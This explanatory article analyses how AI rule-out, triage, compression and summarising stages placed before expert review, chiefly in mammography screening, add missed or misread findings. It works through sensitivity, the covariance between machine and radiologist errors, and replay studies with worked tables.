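# Missed and misread findings when AI triage or compression comes before expert review

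## Machine stages that come before an expert

Experts often review material that a machine has already processed. Before a radiologist (a doctor who interprets medical images) opens a scan, software may have reordered the queue, cleaned up the image or compressed the file. Lawyers in large cases read documents that a search program selected, and fingerprint examiners compare a print from a crime scene with a short list of candidates from a database search. Hospitals and law firms add these stages mainly because they have too much material for the few experts available. But experts can report only on what they receive, and a stage that drops or blurs something important may leave no sign of the change.

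A screening mammogram is an X-ray examination used to look for breast cancer in women without symptoms. In the United States, one radiologist normally reads the images and decides whether to call the woman back for more tests. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the German practice, in which staff take four images, two of each breast, and two radiologists read them independently. If either radiologist finds something suspicious, both discuss it with a head radiologist in a consensus conference, and the programme calls the woman back only if the finding still seems suspicious. Under both systems, at least one person looks at every image.

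The same mammogram could instead go first to a rule-out device, which analyses the images before a radiologist sees them. Fan, Thompson and colleagues, most of them at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), describe such a device in *Use of Expected Utility (EU) to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Rule-Out Devices*. If the device rates the images as free of disease, it takes them out of the radiologist's queue, and the woman gets a negative result that no person has checked. Otherwise the images go to the radiologist as before.

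When software clears a mammogram without a radiologist reading it, the effect depends on whether the woman has cancer and whether the radiologist would have seen it. If she has no cancer, skipping the reading saves a few minutes and may spare her a false alarm. If she has a cancer that the radiologist would have seen, it is missed. If the radiologist would have missed it too, the result is the same either way. The approach is attractive because more than 99% of screening mammograms show no cancer, according to *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*. In a 2026 trial in *Nature Medicine*, whose abstract appears in cancer.fr's *Dépistage, diagnostic, pronostic*, no human read the exams that the software classed as low-risk.

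### What the machine does to the material

A lossy stage is a step before expert review that removes, alters or hides some of the original material. The word "lossy" comes from data compression, where a lossy method shrinks a file by permanently discarding part of it. Machine stages can remove whole cases, select parts of a case, compress or rebuild an image, summarise text, or reorder the queue. Reordering differs from the others because it takes nothing away from what the expert eventually sees. For all five, the effect on the expert's review depends a good deal on whether the expert can get back to the original and how long that takes.

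Rule-out removes whole cases from expert review. The images normally stay in the hospital's archive, and opening any one of them takes no longer than an ordinary reading, but nobody has a reason to do so. Reading them all would use up the time that the machine saved. *AI performance by mammographic density in a retrospective cohort study* estimates that radiologists could leave 55,150 of 99,489 exams unread in a hypothetical Norwegian set-up. Legal document review has the same structure. Lawyers can open a sample of the rejected documents, which are still on the server, but reading all of them would defeat the purpose of the screening.

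Selection within a case is common where recordings are long. A portable heart monitor may run for days, and a swallowed camera films the gut for hours. Software or a technician picks the stretches that look abnormal, and the doctor reads those. If the full recording still exists, the doctor can scroll through it, though this takes longer for longer recordings. An odd excerpt can prompt the doctor to check what came before it, but there is no such prompt when the whole case has been removed from the queue.

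Compression and reconstruction alter the image itself. A compressed file may have lost fine texture, while a reconstruction program computes a picture from the scanner's raw measurements and has to estimate parts of it if those measurements are few or noisy. The expert can return to the original only if it was stored. A pathology laboratory that keeps its glass slides can put one back under the microscope, but a hospital cannot recover the original if it kept only the compressed copy of a scan or if its scanner has overwritten the raw measurements. It can only examine the patient again, perhaps with another dose of radiation, and by then the body may have changed. An altered image can also look complete, so the expert may not think to check the original.

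A doctor reading a machine-written summary can usually open the original, since the patient's record is in the same computer system. Checking a statement in the summary may take a minute, because the doctor can search the record for its source. Finding an omission is harder, because it can mean reading the whole record, which the summary was supposed to make unnecessary.

Reordering the reading queue can delay the images that triage software marks as negative. In *Evaluation of wait time saving effectiveness of triage algorithms* (2023), radiologists without the software read non-emergency images in order of arrival, while those with it read every image marked positive before any marked negative. Emergencies still interrupt the reading of both groups. US rules distinguish triage software from rule-out software. Under FDA's *Classification of the Radiological Computer Aided Triage and Notification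 Software* (2020), a triage device "does not remove cases from a reading queue", and the standard of care remains the default for every case.

Moving some patients forward makes others wait longer, though. Suppose that each scan takes 30 minutes to read and that a patient is third in line, with an hour to wait. If the software moves two later arrivals ahead of her, she waits two hours. The extra hour does no harm if her scan is normal, but it may do serious harm if she has an urgent condition that the software missed or was not built to detect. The risks that FDA lists for such devices include failing to prioritise a positive scan and delaying the review of other patients' images. *A Quantitative Framework to Predict Wait-Time Impacts Due to AI-Triage Devices* (2025) simulates departments that run several triage programs at once, including a case with four programs and nine disease conditions.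 It finds that the balance of time saved and time lost depends on how common each disease is, how long its scans take to read, how busy the department is and how well the programs perform. The benefit also varies among the patients whom triage is meant to help. Studies of triage for pulmonary embolism, a clot in the lung, have disagreed about whether reports come out sooner, and *Impact of AI-Triage on Radiologist Report Turnaround Time* (2025) attributes differences in the time saved to how radiologists organise their work.

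Reordering a queue loses no information as long as someone reads all of it with the usual care. If a department stopped reading the bottom of the list, or began to treat "not flagged" as "normal", it would be using its triage software as a rule-out device, even though the software itself had not changed.

### Findings, misses and the basic measures

A finding is something in the material that a correct review should report, such as a tumour or a relevant document. A miss is a finding that goes unreported. A misread is a finding that the expert sees but judges wrongly, or a false finding that the expert reports. An added miss is a miss that the earlier stage causes, on a finding that the expert would have caught from the original. In the Norwegian set-up, the unread exams included 15 of the 688 cancers that the existing screening programme had detected, so each of the 15 would have been an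 added miss.

The table shows 1,000 screening mammograms, each read by one radiologist without AI. The figures come from a US medical centre that Yala and colleagues studied and Fan and colleagues reanalysed. There, 0.7% of the mammograms were from women with cancer, and the radiologists had a sensitivity of 90.6% and a specificity of 93.5%. The counts are calculated from these percentages and rounded to whole cases.

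| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Called back | 6 | 65 | 71 |
| Not called back | 1 | 928 | 929 |
| Total | 7 | 993 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of real findings that a stage, a reader or a whole path catches. It uses only the cancer column: about 6.3 of the 7 before rounding, which gives the 90.6%. Specificity uses only the other column and is the share of cases without a finding that get a correct negative, here 928 of 993. The recall rate cuts across both. FDA's *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022), its guidance on testing software that marks suspicious areas on images, defines it as the percentage of patients, diseased or not, whom the clinic calls back for further assessment. Here that is 71 in 1,000, or 7.1%, and only about one in eleven of those women has cancer. (In document search, "recall" is the usual word for sensitivity. The two have nothing to do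 with each other.)

Misses and misreads cannot always be told apart from the table. The 65 recalls of women without cancer are misreads. The one cancer in the lower row could be a miss, if the radiologist never noticed it, or a misread, if the radiologist saw a lump and took it for something harmless. To separate the two, a study has to record what the reader noticed as well as what the reader decided.

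Screening programmes rely heavily on the recall rate and the cancer detection rate, which is the number of cancers found per 1,000 women screened (about 6 here). *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* includes eleven breast screening guidelines, all of which use the recall rate and ten of which use the cancer detection rate. Both measures need only the upper row of the table. The lower row is hard to fill in because women with a negative result usually have no further tests, so nobody knows straight away which of them have cancer.

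Filling in that row takes a reference standard, the later or better evidence that a study accepts as the truth. FDA lists biopsy, follow-up imaging and the judgement of independent clinicians among the possible bases. The choice can change the figures a lot. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* used 115,973 mammograms from Britain's National Health Service and followed the women for 39 months. The first human reader had a sensitivity of only 43.7%, less than half the American figure. Such a long follow-up includes cancers found long after the mammogram, some of which were probably invisible or absent on the day. The two countries also screen differently, so the gap doesn't show that American radiologists are twice as good. A sensitivity is therefore close to meaningless without its reference standard, and comparisons are safest within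 one study, where all the readers are measured against the same standard.

### Before the expert, or alongside

Many software tools analyze the same images as an expert without limiting what the expert can see. The FDA distinguishes two kinds of software that mark suspicious areas. A second-reader device shows its marks only after the clinician has finished an ordinary reading, while a concurrent device makes its marks available throughout. Either may influence the clinician for better or worse, but the clinician can see the whole image with both.

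*Prospective evaluation of artificial intelligence integration into breast cancer screening* describes GEMINI, a British study that used the AI software's results only after human readers had made their decision. Two people read every mammogram, a third settled disagreements, and none of them could see the software's results. A case went to an additional panel of two or three senior readers only if the first readers had decided not to call the woman back but the software had flagged her mammogram. The panel saw the regions that the software had marked. If the software missed a cancer, the woman was therefore no worse off than she would have been without it.

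The two designs affect sensitivity and specificity in opposite ways. Fan and colleagues point out that if radiologists read the remaining cases exactly as they did before, rule-out cannot raise sensitivity or lower specificity. The machine removes some cancers that the radiologist would have caught, along with some false alarms, but it cannot add detections. In a design like GEMINI's, all the original call-backs stand and the panel can only add to them, so sensitivity cannot fall, but there are more readings and more false alarms. Only a machine placed before the expert can keep the expert from seeing material. The overall loss then depends on how often the machine and the expert fail on the same cases.

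Labels are a poor guide to which design is in use. *Artificial Intelligence as a Triage Partner in Breast Cancer Screening* (Yao and Chae, 2026) discusses a Norwegian proposal in which software reads each exam first and only those it rates as high-risk go to a radiologist for a "second read". This is rule-out, although the term suggests a second opinion. The proposal would cut human reading by about 70%. In a programme with two readers per exam, dropping one reader from every exam would cut it by only half, so at least two in five exams would have no human reader (leaving consensus meetings aside). The useful check on any such scheme is whether a person opens the case even when the machine finds nothing.

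### Losses in present practice

Some information is usually lost before expert review even without the new machine. Technicians were choosing excerpts from heart recordings long before anyone proposed using newer software to do it, and the cardiologist who signs the report may never have seen the rest. Many hospitals and laboratories already store and send images in compressed form. Both stages are lossy, though people who work with them every day may no longer think of them that way.

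Hurried reading can have the same effect as a machine stage before the expert. The expert has the whole image, but any area that nobody looks at properly is still lost to the review. Pressure to hurry has grown. *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation* cites one study in which the workload of on-call radiologists in an emergency department quadrupled between 2006 and 2020, and another that found a 60% rise in billed work among more than 35,000 academic radiologists from 2008 to 2020. American screening produces about 40 million mammograms a year, most of them read by one person.

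The number of misses a new machine adds depends on how the images would have been read without it. Suppose the same rule-out device sets aside the same ten cancers in two countries. In the first, one overworked radiologist would have read the images and found perhaps seven of the ten, so the device adds seven misses. In the second, two independent readers might have found nine, so the device would add nine.

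## How misses add up across two stages

Added misses are the dropped cancers that the radiologists would have caught, and they are hard to count. A manufacturer can test a device on its own and publish its sensitivity, and most screening programmes have some idea of how sensitive their radiologists are. But neither figure shows how the radiologists would have done on the particular cancers that the device drops.

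### Combined sensitivity

Consider a path in which the machine must pass a finding and the expert must then catch it. Assume that the expert reads every case that arrives exactly as before. (Real readers may not, once they know that a machine has gone first.) Let *m* be the share of real findings that the machine passes, and *e* the share that the expert would catch from the original material. Then

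path sensitivity = *m* × *e* + *c*

where *c* is the covariance between the two successes among true findings. For yes-or-no outcomes like these, the covariance is the share of findings on which both stages succeed, minus the share on which both would succeed if their errors were unrelated. The formula therefore holds by definition, whatever the machine and the expert are like. The practical difficulty is finding out *c*.

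If *c* is zero, the errors are independent. If it is positive, the machine and the expert tend to fail on the same findings, and if it is negative, the machine tends to drop findings the expert would have caught. Conditional dependence usually takes the form of a positive *c*. "Conditional" means that the comparison includes only cases that truly have the finding. Agreement over all cases is nearly useless as a guide, because a machine and a radiologist agree on most screening exams when most women have no cancer and both call them negative. *Two imperfect tests*, a course chapter on diagnostic testing, gives the example of two tests for the same antibodies, one in blood and one in milk, and says it is hard to pretend that they are independent. A radiologist and a program that analyse the same X-ray are at least as closely related.

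The path's sensitivity has limits even when *c* is unknown. It is at most the smaller of *m* and *e*, because the path cannot catch more than its weaker stage does. It is lowest when the two stages never miss the same finding, because their misses then add up, leaving a sensitivity of *m* + *e* − 1 (or zero, if that is negative). *Two imperfect tests* credits Dendukuri and Joseph (2001) with the equivalent limits on the covariance *c*, which lies between −(1 − *m*)(1 − *e*) and min(*m*, *e*) − *me*.

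In an example with 1,000 cancers, an expert working alone would catch 900 and a machine passes 980. The table shows the outcomes if their errors are independent, and if they overlap as much or as little as possible.

| | Independent errors | Machine drops only what the expert would have missed | Machine drops only what the expert would have caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passed and caught | 882 | 900 | 880 |
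| Passed but missed by the expert | 98 | 80 | 100 |
| Dropped, expert would have caught (added misses) | 18 | 0 | 20 |
| Dropped, expert would have missed | 2 | 20 | 0 |

Independent errors are close to the worst case here, because the expert would have caught about 18 of any 20 cancers picked at random. The true figure can be only slightly worse than 882, but it could be a good deal better. If the machine dropped 50 cancers instead of 20, the path would catch between 850 and 900, and 855 with independent errors, so the range would extend further on both sides of the independent figure. If the machine dropped 20 but the expert caught only 700, the path would catch between 680 and 700, and 686 with independent errors. That range is as wide as the original one, but the independent figure is further from the worst case.

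The number of added misses always equals the number of findings the machine drops multiplied by the expert's sensitivity on those findings. The machine's own sensitivity determines only how many findings it drops. Suppose a second machine passes only 960 of the 1,000 cancers, but the expert would have missed all 40 that it drops. The two stages together still catch 900 cancers, which is 18 more than with a machine that passes 980 and errs independently of the expert. A buyer who compared the two machines on sensitivity alone would choose the one that leads to more missed cancers.

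Correlation coefficients can also mislead, because a correlation that looks modest may be close to the maximum possible. In the middle column of the table, the overlap is as large as it can be, yet the correlation between the machine's success and the expert's is only about 0.43. It cannot reach 1 because the expert misses five times as many cancers as the machine drops, so the machine kept most of the cancers the expert misses.

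### Why a filter should share the expert's errors

Engineers who combine two fallible components usually want them to fail on different occasions. Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003), in *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, apply this idea to software that marks suspicious areas on a mammogram while the reader still sees the whole image. In the first of their two models, a feature is missed only if both the software and the reader overlook it. The probability of a miss is the product of their failure rates plus the covariance, so misses are more likely when both tend to fail on the same features. They point out that an algorithm could be very useful if it were especially good at the cancers that readers find hardest, even if it were much worse on most others.

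The same algorithm would make a poor filter. Its ability to detect hard cancers would help little, because the radiologist would still miss many of the ones it passed. It would also do harm by dropping other cancers, most of which the radiologist would have caught.

The difference comes from how the two results combine. In rule-out, a woman is called back only if both the machine and the expert are positive. In rule-in, a positive result from the machine is enough for a call-back, and the radiologist reads the remaining cases. With the 1,000 cancers above, rule-in would catch 998 if errors were independent, 980 if the machine failed only where the expert did, and all 1,000 if they never failed together. (These counts ignore false alarms, which a machine this sensitive would produce in large numbers.) In each case, the rule-in and rule-out totals add up to 1,880, the sum of what the machine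 and the expert catch separately, so more overlap in their misses raises the rule-out total and lowers the rule-in total by the same amount. *Conditional Dependence Between Tests Affects the Diagnosis and Surveillance of Animal Diseases* (Stryhn, Lind and colleagues, 2000) covers the rule-in case for veterinary blood tests: positive dependence between sensitivities lowers the sensitivity of a pair of tests when either positive counts.

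Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues (2026) prove a more general version in *A theory of ROC analysis of rule-out and rule-in diagnostics*. A radiologist's sensitivity depends on their threshold for calling women back. Calling women back on slighter suspicion catches more cancers but also raises more false alarms. A receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve shows this trade-off by plotting sensitivity against the false-alarm rate at every threshold. The area under the curve (AUC) summarises it in one number, with 1 for a perfect test and 0.5 for guessing. Mastrianni, Fan and colleagues fix the software's cut-off but let the radiologist's threshold vary. They link the software's and radiologist's scores with a copula, a function that lets them change the correlation between the scores without changing the accuracy of either the software or the radiologist.

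For rule-out, the area under the combined curve rises as the correlation on diseased cases rises, and falls as the correlation on healthy cases rises. For rule-in, both effects reverse. The proof for rule-out turns on one term. At given thresholds, the share of cancers that both rate as positive is

1 − (share the software rates negative) − (share the radiologist rates negative) + (share both rate negative)

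The first two shares depend only on the software and the radiologist taken separately. A stronger correlation between the two raises the last share, so the path catches more cancers. In healthy cases, a stronger correlation also lets more false alarms through. This holds for several standard copulas, and for any other in which dependence grows steadily with a single parameter.

The best filter for a given radiologist would miss the same cancers as the radiologist but raise its false alarms on different healthy women. The theorem compares machines of equal accuracy, so it doesn't justify choosing a machine that misses many more cancers just because its errors resemble the radiologist's. Shared misses also don't recover any cancers, so the best rule-out path in the table still misses the 100 that the expert already missed. Some proposals use one program both to clear the women with the lowest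 scores and to call back those with the highest. Correlated errors then have opposite effects at the two ends, and the net effect depends on where the cut-offs lie.

### The Emory mammograms

Mastrianni and colleagues also tested the theory on real readings. Their first set of images came from Emory University in Atlanta, and the test portion had 119 images with cancer and 271 without. The software had placed second in a 2023 public competition. It was less accurate than the radiologists, with an AUC of 0.789 against an estimated 0.847. At each of three cut-offs, Mastrianni and colleagues changed the radiologists' original decision to "negative" for every image that the software scored below the cut-off, then recalculated sensitivity.

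The radiologists' sensitivity on their own was 0.763. In the table, the independent figures are that number multiplied by the software's sensitivity, and the counts are the published rates converted to whole numbers of images.

| Software sensitivity | Cancer images dropped | Path sensitivity if independent | Path sensitivity reported | Added misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 2 | 0.748 | 0.765 | 0 |
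| 0.85 | 18 | 0.649 | 0.697 | 8 |
| 0.723 | 33 | 0.552 | 0.622 | 17 |

The first row cannot be right as it stands, because the path's sensitivity of 0.765 is higher than the radiologists' own 0.763, and changing some decisions to "negative" cannot add a detection. With 119 cancers, 91 detections give 0.765 and 90 give 0.756, so no whole number of detections gives 0.763. All the other sensitivities in the table match whole numbers. The radiologists therefore probably caught 91, and the 0.763 is a slip or has a different denominator. If so, the most cautious cut-off dropped two cancer images but lost no detections, because the radiologists had missed both. The correction is too small to affect the other two rows.

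In those rows, assuming independence overstates the loss. At the middle cut-off, the radiologists had caught 8 of the 18 cancer images the software dropped (44%), compared with 83 of the 101 it passed (82%). At the strictest cut-off, they had caught 17 of the 33 it dropped. So the cancers the software dropped were disproportionately ones the radiologists had also missed. In both rows, the reported sensitivity lies about two-fifths of the way from the figure calculated by assuming independence to the highest possible figure.

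With only 18 dropped images, a result of 8 is compatible with a true rate anywhere from about a quarter to two-thirds, and the uncertainty is greater if several images show the same woman's cancer. The direction of the result is still fairly certain. Software and radiologist scores on cancers were clearly positively correlated in each of the study's three sets of mammograms (0.40 at Emory), and models that assumed the scores were independent fitted worse than those that used the measured correlations.

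On the healthy images, the correlation was only 0.09, and false alarms behaved almost as if they were independent. The radiologists alone had raised about 63 false alarms on the 271 images. At the middle cut-off, 32 of these remained, and 31 would be expected if the errors were independent. The Emory pairing was therefore favourable for rule-out by the terms of the theorem, but it still lost 8 of 91 detections at that cut-off. Whether 31 fewer false alarms make up for that loss depends on expected utility, which puts a value on each outcome. The trade-off would also be very different in ordinary screening, where cancers are far rarer than the 30% in this test set.

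### Shared difficulty

A machine and an expert can fail on the same cases without influencing each other. Strigini and colleagues explain this by assigning each case one probability that the machine will fail on it and another that the expert will. If both probabilities tend to be high for the same cases, the failures are correlated overall, even though they are independent on any single case.

Suppose that 900 of the 1,000 cancers in the earlier example are easy and 100 are hard, and that the machine's and the expert's errors are independent within each group. The machine passes on all of the easy cancers and 80 of the hard ones, for a total of 980. An expert reading all 1,000 would catch 97% of the easy cancers and 27% of the hard ones, for a total of 900. The 20 cancers the machine drops are all hard, so the expert would have caught only about five of them. The two stages together therefore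 catch about 895 cancers, instead of the 882 expected if the errors were independent across all 1,000.

*Effects of incorrect computer-aided detection (CAD) output on human decision-making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) provides direct evidence that readers tend to miss the same cancers as a program. In the study, 19 British readers judged 60 sets of mammograms, 30 of them with cancer, without seeing where a program had marked the images. They made the right decision 90% of the time on the ten cancers the program had marked correctly, 66% on the 11 where it had marked only the wrong places, and 46% on the nine it had left unmarked. Because the readers never saw the marks, the cancers themselves must account for the pattern. If the program had cleared every unmarked mammogram before expert review, each reader would have lost on average about four cancers they would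 otherwise have caught, compared with six if the program's misses and the readers' misses were independent. The researchers deliberately chose a set with many program failures, so the percentages describe those 30 cancers and not screening in general.

Six experienced readers later reviewed the 30 unmarked cancers, knowing where each one was, and Alberdi and colleagues concluded that six of the cancers were probably undetectable by mammography. Excluding those six raises the original readers' success on unmarked cancers from 46% to 54%, still well below 90%. Undetectable cancers therefore explain part of the overlap, but not most of it.

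Invisible cancers do affect the measured covariance, however, so the choice of reference standard matters again. If 100 invisible cancers are added to the original 1,000, and both the machine and the expert miss them all, the expert's sensitivity falls to 82% and the machine's to 89%. Multiplying the two now predicts 802 detections, but the path still catches 882 if the errors on the visible cancers are independent. The covariance is now large and positive, although the number of added misses is still 18. A count of added misses is therefore easier to compare between studies than a correlation.

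A Swedish set of mammograms, which Mastrianni and colleagues also analysed, may show this effect. Its correlation on cancers was 0.67, much higher than Emory's. When the software was set to pass half of the healthy women, radiologist sensitivity fell by at most 0.002 in each of four groups of breast density (the amount of dense tissue, which can hide a tumour on an X-ray). But the reference standard included cancers found up to two years after the exam, some of which were probably invisible at the time. The software was also more accurate than the radiologists, so it would have dropped fewer visible cancers anyway.

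Breast density may be one shared difficulty. From the least dense group to the densest, the AUC fell from 0.953 to 0.859 for the software and from 0.924 to 0.783 for the radiologists. But the correlation stayed between 0.60 and 0.67 within all four density groups, and it should have nearly disappeared if density were the main reason they failed together. Most of the shared difficulty must therefore have other causes, perhaps the size or faintness of the tumours.

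Shared difficulty also affects which of a machine's failures are worth fixing. In their second model, Strigini and colleagues use invented but realistic figures for a population in which 90% of cancers are easy and 10% are difficult. The marking software fails on 7% of the easy cancers and 41% of the difficult ones. Readers miss 14% of easy cancers when the software has succeeded and 18% when it has failed. They miss 40% and 90% of difficult cancers in the same two situations. The model can also describe rule-out if we assume that readers miss every cancer on which the software fails, since they never see it. The table compares the share of cancers missed under each arrangement, with the rule-out column calculated from the same figures.

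| | Software marks areas, reader sees everything | Software rules cases out |
|---|---|---|
| Original software | 18.9% | 24.5% |
| One-tenth as many failures on easy cancers | 18.7% | 19.6% |
| One-tenth as many failures on difficult cancers | 17.1% | 22.3% |

Better detection of difficult cancers helps more in marking software, because readers find most of the easy ones without help, while better detection of easy cancers helps more in rule-out. Software developed to support readers may therefore be strong on difficult cancers, which is less useful when a hospital uses it as a filter.

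The share of cancers missed also depends on the mix of cases. Strigini and colleagues describe a hypothetical trial in which 20% of the cancers are difficult instead of 10%. In that trial, readers using marking software miss 23.5% of the cancers instead of 18.9%, even though the software and the readers are the same. For the same reason, a covariance measured in one clinic may not hold in another.

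### Three stages or more

Many real paths have more than two stages. A hospital may compress an image, pass it through a filter and only then give it to a radiologist. The general rule is to multiply the sensitivity of the first stage by that of the second among findings that survived the first, and then by that of the third among findings that survived both. In terms of covariance, for three stages with sensitivities *a*, *b* and *e*, the formula is

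path sensitivity = *a* × *b* × *e* + *a* × cov(*b*, *e*) + *b* × cov(*a*, *e*) + *e* × cov(*a*, *b*) + *t*

where cov stands for the covariance between the successes of two stages, and *t* is a further term for the joint behaviour of all three. Because of *t*, a laboratory that has studied every pair of stages can still get the total wrong.

The path can do no better than its weakest stage, and at worst the losses from every stage add up. If compression makes 10 of the 1,000 cancers unrecognisable and the filter drops 20, the path catches 873 with independent errors, 870 at worst and 900 at best. The lossy stages can never add more misses than the total they would cause separately, here 30. A hospital can use that total as an upper limit even if it knows nothing about the correlations.

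When two stages lose the same findings, removing one stage at a time can also fail to reveal the loss. Suppose the compression and the filter would each lose the same ten cancers, all of which the radiologist would have caught from the originals. A hospital that removes only the compression finds no improvement, because the filter still drops those cancers, and removing only the filter doesn't help either, because the compression still obscures them. Both stages look harmless in these tests, though together they cause ten added misses.

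### Misreads

All of these formulas treat a finding as either passed on intact or lost. That suits rule-out, where the radiologist sees either the original image or nothing. The formulas also cover false alarms in rule-out if false-alarm rates replace sensitivities and the covariance is taken over healthy cases.

When a stage alters the material, *e*, the expert's sensitivity on the original, no longer applies, and the calculation needs experts' sensitivity on the altered version instead. For example, a compressed image may still show a cluster of calcium specks but blur the edges that would have made it look malignant, so the radiologist sees the cluster and judges it harmless. Alteration can also help, as when removing noise makes a faint tumour visible, so experts may catch findings they would have missed on the original. The upper limit on the path's sensitivity then no longer holds,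 and net figures can hide losses. If experts catch 900 cancers from the originals and 890 from the altered images, they may have missed 10 that they caught before, or missed 30 and caught 20 new ones.

Strigini and colleagues tried to separate noticing a feature from classifying it. In their first model, a cancer goes unreported if neither the software nor the reader notices it, or if either notices it but the reader then judges it harmless. They found the two steps hard to measure separately because readers may not consciously work in two steps, and the first step leaves no clear record of its results. They also doubted that readers judge a feature the same way whether or not the software has pointed it out.

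False findings are a further problem that sensitivity does not measure. A reconstruction program can produce a shadow that matches nothing in the patient, or a summary can state a diagnosis that is not in the record. The expert may read this material correctly and still reach a wrong conclusion. Only a comparison with the original, or with what later happened to the patient, can reveal the error.

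## How the loss is measured

To identify an added miss, researchers need two readings of the same case, one after the machine stage and one of the original material. Ordinary practice produces only one. Researchers can test the machine alone, run it on cases experts have already read, put the same people through both paths, or assign people to a path at random and follow them for years. Each of these designs generally costs more than the one before it but needs fewer assumptions.

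### Testing the machine alone

A standalone test runs the software on cases with a known outcome. In *Artificial intelligence in BreastScreen Norway*, software scored each mammogram from 1 to 10. It gave the top score to 92.7% of the 949 cancers that radiologists had found at screening, but to 40.0% of the 305 interval cancers, which were diagnosed after a screening round had failed to find them. Its sensitivity at that cut-off was therefore 93% for the screen-detected cancers and 80% for both groups combined.

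Suppose Norway's screening programme had used this software as a filter and passed on only the exams with the top score. About 69 screen-detected cancers had lower scores. Radiologists had caught these, so the filter would have added them to the programme's misses. The programme had already missed the 183 interval cancers with lower scores. The overall sensitivity of 80% counts both groups as misses, and a test that doesn't record what the radiologists decided can't separate them.

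Standalone results can still help to predict how a whole path will perform, but only together with the radiologists' ROC curve and the two correlations that Mastrianni and colleagues measured, one for diseased and one for healthy patients. The saving in work is much easier to predict. If *p* is the share of patients with the disease, then

share ruled out = (1 − *p*) × specificity + *p* × (1 − sensitivity)

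where both measures are the software's own. For a rare disease, the result is almost the same as the specificity. A standalone test is therefore enough to estimate the workload a device will save.

Even the standalone figures may not hold in another clinic. *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* estimates the best cut-off for each of three types of X-ray equipment and for all three together. A filter might start to drop more cancers after a clinic replaces its equipment, even if the software hasn't changed.

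### Replaying the machine over past readings

In a replay, researchers run the software on images that radiologists have already read and change the radiologist's decision to "negative" for each exam the software would have excluded. Mastrianni and colleagues did this with the Emory mammograms. Yala and colleagues (2019), in *A Deep Learning Model to Triage Screening Mammograms*, did it with 26,540 exams from the US medical centre described earlier. The radiologists had caught 173 of 191 cancers and called back 1,724 healthy women. The software would have excluded 19.3% of the exams, including one of the 173 detected cancers and 189 of the false alarms. Sensitivity fell from 90.6% to 90.1%, and specificity rose from 93.5% to 94.2%.

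A filter can remove call-backs but not add any, so neither change could have gone the other way. A gain in specificity is therefore weak evidence that the software works. Excluding the same share of exams at random would have removed about 333 false alarms instead of 189. That would have raised specificity to 94.7%, higher than with the real software, but it would also have lost about 33 detected cancers. In Yala's replay, the software's achievement was to exclude a fifth of the exams while losing only one cancer.

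Sensitivity can rise in a replay if the software does more than rule out exams. *AI-integrated Screening to Replace Double Reading of Mammograms* reports a replay of 249,402 mammograms. In one scenario, software replaced both radiologists for the exams with the lowest and highest risk. Sensitivity rose by 1.33 percentage points because the software's decisions on high-risk exams could add detections.

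Larsen, Aglen and colleagues (2022), in *Possible strategies for use of artificial intelligence in screen-reading of mammograms*, ran commercial software on 122,969 Norwegian exams, each already read by two radiologists. The screening programme had found cancer in 0.61% of them. Detection fell to 0.60% when the software excluded half of the exams, 0.58% when it excluded 70% and 0.53% when it excluded 90%. Fan and colleagues later reanalysed these results but misreported the excluded shares as 30%, 50% and 70%, which makes the software look worse than it was.

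The table converts the results of these two replays, and of a third, into counts. The third comes from *A novel statistical framework for quantifying risks and benefits of AI automation*, in which Bernstein and colleagues ran open-source software on 114,229 American exams. The cancers lost are all added misses. The figures for Yala's software at 50% come from rounded percentages.

| Replay | Exams excluded | Detected cancers lost | False alarms avoided | False alarms avoided per cancer lost |
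|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yala | 19.3% | 1 of 173 | 189 | 189 |
| Yala | 50% | 15 of 173 | about 670 | 45 |
| Bernstein | 36% | 30 of 716 | 2,444 | 81 |
| Bernstein | 75% | 141 of 716 | 5,803 | 41 |
| Larsen | 50% | 17 of 752 | 678 | 40 |
| Larsen | 70% | 33 of 752 | 1,299 | 39 |
| Larsen | 90% | 99 of 752 | 2,360 | 24 |

The more the software excludes, the fewer false alarms it avoids for each cancer it misses. In Norway, raising the share excluded from 70% to 90% would have missed another 66 cancers and avoided another 1,061 false alarms, or only 16 for each additional cancer missed. Comparisons between the studies are less reliable because the countries screen differently and the studies used different software. The Norwegian radiologists also raised far fewer false alarms to begin with, so there were fewer to avoid.

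A replay has to assume that radiologists would read the remaining exams as they did before, because the only recorded readings were made when they read every exam. But cancer would be more common among the remaining exams. In the original Norwegian data, about one exam in 164 had a cancer that the programme detected. After the software excluded 90% of the exams, the figure would have been about one in 19. Radiologists who see cancer that often will probably call women back more readily.

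Fan and colleagues expect radiologists to adjust in this way and argue that a replay therefore gives a lower limit on the path's real performance. That is true if the adjustment helps, but it could hurt, for example if radiologists raised many more false alarms without finding more cancers.

In the replay with a 50% cut-off, Larsen and colleagues counted 45 interval cancers among the exams that would still have gone to a consensus meeting. If the radiologists at those meetings had found all 45 with the software's help, the gain would have more than made up for the 17 lost cancers. With a 90% cut-off, there were only 33 such interval cancers and 99 lost cancers, so finding all 33 would not have made up for the loss.

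Bernstein and colleagues assumed that radiologists would catch some of the cancers they had previously missed among the exams the software passed on to them. At the 36% cut-off there were 129 such cancers, so radiologists would have to catch 23% of them to offset the 30 added misses. They used 30% for illustration, stressing that nobody knows the true percentage, and therefore estimated no overall increase in missed cancers.

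Every added miss in a rule-out replay is a cancer that doctors confirmed after a radiologist called the woman back, so undiagnosed cancers are a smaller problem than they might seem. A bigger limitation is that a replay cannot test a stage that alters the images, because the radiologists read only the originals.

### Weighing cancers against false alarms

A rule-out replay nearly always gives lower sensitivity and higher specificity, so those two figures alone cannot show whether the new path is better. Combining them into a single summary number, such as AUC, can hide the loss. *Can we reduce the workload of mammographic screening* tested software on 2,652 exams that 101 radiologists had read in earlier studies. Excluding 47% of the exams also excluded 7% of the true positives, yet the radiologists' average AUC did not change.

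Fan and colleagues suggest two alternatives. One is predictive values, which start from the result instead of the disease. The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of called-back women who have cancer, and the negative predictive value (NPV) is the share of women with a negative result who do not. If both rise, the new path is better, even if its sensitivity has fallen. PPV is sure to rise in a replay if the software does better than guessing, so only NPV needs to be checked.

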